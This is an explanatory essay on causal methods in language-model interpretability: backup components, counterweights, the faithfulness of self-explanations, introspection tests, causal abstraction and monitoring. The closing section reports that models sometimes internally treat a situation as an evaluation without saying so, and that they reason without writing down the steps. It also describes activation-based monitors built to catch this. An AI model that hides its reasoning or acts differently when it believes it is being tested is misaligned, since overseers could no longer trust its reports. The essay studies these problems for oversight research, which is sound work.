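The evidence for backups is much better. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the language model GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues identified attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled one of these heads, others that had contributed little partly compensated for the loss.

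McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, replacing an attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more to the original answer than it did in the intact network. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

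Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that several families of models compensate for the removal of individual heads, on ordinary text rather than selected prompts. The amount of compensation varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. In those cases, removing a head that supported an answer would make the answer more likely, so the test would get the direction of the head's influence wrong.

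Mueller writes that when one component backs up another, ablation (disabling a component) will find the main cause and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, removing the main component would not change the output, and a tester would miss both.

### Holding the backup still

The Halpern-Pearl definition handles preemption by holding the backup route at its actual value, and activation patching lets us do this in a model. Suppose a main component adds 10 to the score for "Rome", a backup adds nothing, and the model answers "Rome" if the total is at least 5. If we remove the main component, the backup makes up 7 of the lost 10 points, so the model still answers "Rome".

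| Intervention | Main component | Backup | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | Rome |
| Remove the main component | 0 | 7 | 7 | Rome |
| Remove the main component, hold the backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Something else |
| Remove the backup | 10 | 0 | 10 | Rome |

An ordinary ablation suggests that the main component contributes 3 points and did not decide the answer. Holding the backup at 0 shows that the main component contributes 10 points and is an actual cause of the answer. The backup is not an actual cause, because removing it makes no difference, no matter what we hold fixed.

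McGrath and colleagues measure something close to this with a layer's "direct effect", the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. They ask whether we should consider the original layer or the compensating ones responsible for an answer, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Under the modified definition, the original layer is responsible in a case like the one in the table.

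But holding everything else fixed blocks any effect a component has through later ones. In their experiments, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. To find a cause that works through later components, we have to hold its backup fixed and let the rest of the network respond, so we need to know which components are backups. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so for any one of them there are more than 10⁴³ sets of other heads we could hold fixed.

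The combination we create, with the main component missing and the backup idle, may also never occur in normal use. The same objection applies to the case where Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. This problem matters more in a network because later layers may respond unpredictably to activations unlike any they received in training.

### Backups or counterweights

Calling these components "backups" suggests that they switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. They studied four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference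 between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the original verdict:

contribution = *b* + γλ

Here *b* is the component's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose *b* is 1 and γ is −2. The component then contributes −1 in the normal model, opposing the verdict, and +1 when we remove the signal. It follows the same rule in both cases, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A tester who compared only the two values would conclude that the component had started compensating for the missing signal.

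The measured contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the signal's strength varied, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays that reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same straight-line pattern, all as counterweights.

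The researchers chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for networks in general. A smooth curve other than a line might also fit.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some apparent cases of preemption differ in structure from the rock-throwing example, where Billy's rock does nothing to the bottle because Suzy's hits first. In these cases, the second component is a counterweight that works against the answer while the main component supports it, and stops doing so when the main component is inactive. Holding the counterweight at its normal value still shows how much the main component contributes, but it would be wrong to describe the counterweight as an idle backup in the normal run.

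### Chains of dependence

Mueller's other argument concerns explanations with several steps. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if no boulder had come. The boulder is not a cause of the survival under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition either, because the hiker still lives if we hold the ducking fixed and remove the boulder.

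Dependence does carry along a chain if, for example, both every route from the first event to the last passes through the middle one and the first event can give the middle one any of its possible values. In a neural network, many neurons usually influence each later neuron, and information can bypass any one of them. Mueller therefore advises against assuming that one component affects another just because a chain of tested links connects them.

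Requiring every component to affect the final answer creates the opposite problem. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that the small model Pythia 70M uses to continue numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit did not show where that feature came from. Mueller used the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the second detected sequences of numbers, and those in the third detected increasing sequences. The search also found features for citations, which probably reflected the text sample more than the model's ability to count.

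The same caution applies to a self-explanation such as "I noticed the insult, which made me check for threats, which led me to flag the message". Each causal claim could be true even if the model would have flagged the message without the insult.

Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones, and counting a component as relevant if either change affects the behavior. Researchers should also test combinations of components, adding one at a time where an exhaustive search would take too long. Mueller's other suggestions are to keep some links that matter only locally, use more varied data, and practice on small networks with known redundancies. Activating components would reveal both detectors in an OR gate, but it would also reveal an idle backup. A tester who wants to know what produced a particular answer therefore still has to hold components at their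 actual values.

### Comparing the origins of an answer and its explanation

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses patching to test self-explanations directly. The model answers a question and then explains its answer. The researchers replace a few key words in the question so that a different answer becomes correct. They run the model on the altered question and copy in activations from the original run, one layer and one word position at a time. For each copy, they record how much it raises the probability of the original answer. They repeat the procedure for the words of the explanation.

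This produces two grids of numbers, one showing which activations help restore the answer and one showing which help restore the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the two grids. It is 1 if the patterns match exactly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be opposites.

The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each before and after training to follow instructions, on 100 questions from each of three datasets.

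| Model size | Common-sense questions, before and after | Inference between sentences, before and after | Illogical statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.11 | −0.06 → 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

The trained versions scored higher in all nine comparisons. However, the untrained versions saw three worked examples before each question and the trained ones saw none, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

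The method partly answers Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, because a network that computed its answer and its explanation along separate pathways should score poorly. But the method does not check whether the explanation is true. A model could compute a false explanation from the same activations that produced its answer and still get a high score. And because the answer is part of the model's input when it writes the explanation, the two may share activations simply because the explanation repeats the answer.

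### How Claude adds two numbers

To check the content of an explanation, researchers have to find out what the network did and compare the explanation with it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) does this for an addition problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

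The researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95, so no carrying is needed.

Claude's explanation was therefore false as an account of its internal steps. It would still pass many tests of necessity, because changing the 6 or the 9 changes the answer as the school method implies. Both methods give the right total for any pair of numbers, so we couldn't tell from the model's answers which one it used.

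The tracing has weaknesses too. The researchers built the circuit from a replacement network that imitates Claude with more interpretable components, then checked parts of it by intervening on Claude itself. They said the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Models that report on their internal states

Claude probably learned to describe carrying from human texts, which would explain why its description did not match its calculation. Researchers have since tested whether a model's reports about itself ever depend on the internal states they describe.

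In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Because the experimenter chose the concept, the correct report is known in advance, which is rarely true when a model explains itself in ordinary use.

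In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model's self-report is closer to a claim about causes. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. The report thus depended on the model's earlier internal state and not just on the text. That is the right kind of cause for a self-report, but the report was still wrong about what produced the word, because Lindsey had inserted it.

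Training can improve such reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on the results of interpretability experiments, including activation patching, then asked them to predict the results of new ones. A model generally explained its own computations better than another model did, even a more capable one. This suggests that it was using some information about itself that the other model lacked. But the quality of the training is limited by the quality of the experiments that supply the correct answers.

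### When several circuits fit

Researchers who can see every activation may still find more than one explanation. In the OR gate, *A* and *C* form a circuit that produces the flag, and so do *B* and *C*. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually show only that a circuit is sufficient for a behavior, and do not claim that it is the smallest such circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied how often more than one explanation fits the same network. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network, more than one fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places. If this happens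 in tiny networks, a circuit that passes its tests in a large language model may well have alternatives that nobody has looked for.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to remove a behavior. It is less satisfactory for someone asking whether the threat or the insult produced a flag, if the flag traces to the threat in one circuit and to the insult in another.

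Whether a component counts as a cause also depends on how we divide the model into components. Suppose two attention heads in the same layer are each enough to produce a flag. If we treat the whole layer as one variable, the layer is a but-for cause because the flag depends on it. If we treat each head as a separate variable, the flag doesn't depend on either head alone, and the two heads are a joint cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

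Researchers disagree about which variables to use. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as features that are easier to interpret. Mueller warns that this takes a lot of computing power and that the features may no longer fit after developers retrain the model.

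In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that the neurons themselves are the right units. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and are predictable. Even if the hypothesis is correct, someone still has to decide which neurons to group together, because a self-explanation mentions things like "the threat", which the network may represent with many neurons.

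### Causal abstraction

Researchers using causal abstraction try to choose the variables by starting from an explanation. They write the explanation as a small causal model, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and test whether the small model and the network respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks in 2021. The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the small model predicts the network's output. Researchers set a variable in the small model to the value it has for another input, patch in the network's matching activations from that input, and compare the outputs.

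To apply this to Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, suppose we copy values from 12 + 21, which equals 33 and involves no carrying.

| Value copied from 12 + 21 | Prediction if the model carries | Prediction if it combines an estimate with the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the total (3) | 93 | 93 |
| Carried digit (0) | 85 | No such variable |
| Estimate of the total (28 to 37) | No such variable | 35 |

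Copying the last digit can't distinguish the explanations, because both predict 93. Copying other parts of the network could provide evidence that ordinary sums can't. If copying one part gives 85, and the same part gives the right results for many other pairs of sums, that is evidence that the model carries. A result of 35 from copying another part would be evidence for the estimate.

The matching part can be a single neuron or a pattern spread across many neurons. Researchers can use a method called distributed alignment search to look for a pattern that behaves like the variable. Mueller objects that they need a hypothesis before they can start, and that they can't learn from a poor score what is wrong with it. Needing a hypothesis is less of a problem when testing a self-explanation, since the model has supplied one, but if it fails, the method is little help in finding the true explanation.

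A more serious objection is that a flexible enough search can find almost any algorithm in a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also obtained perfect matching scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. In such cases the matching procedure does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

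Researchers can prevent this by allowing only simple matches, such as directions in activation space. The result then depends on the assumption that the network represents its variables that simply. Researchers using causal abstraction must therefore still choose the variables, though the method makes their choice explicit and testable.

### From complete mechanisms to practical monitoring

Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved hard, and these difficulties have influenced what the leading research teams try to do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering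 towards solving particular problems.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is that Anthropic has to investigate real incidents, and it often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which part of its situation drove the decision. These are questions about actual causes, and investigators still need to answer them even though the team has given up waiting for a full description of the network.

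Translating activations into text has proved easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on such tools, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

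The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description could also correctly report what an activation contains without identifying a cause, because a network can hold information it never uses. If a description mentions that the model suspects it is being tested, investigators still have to alter that part of the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes.
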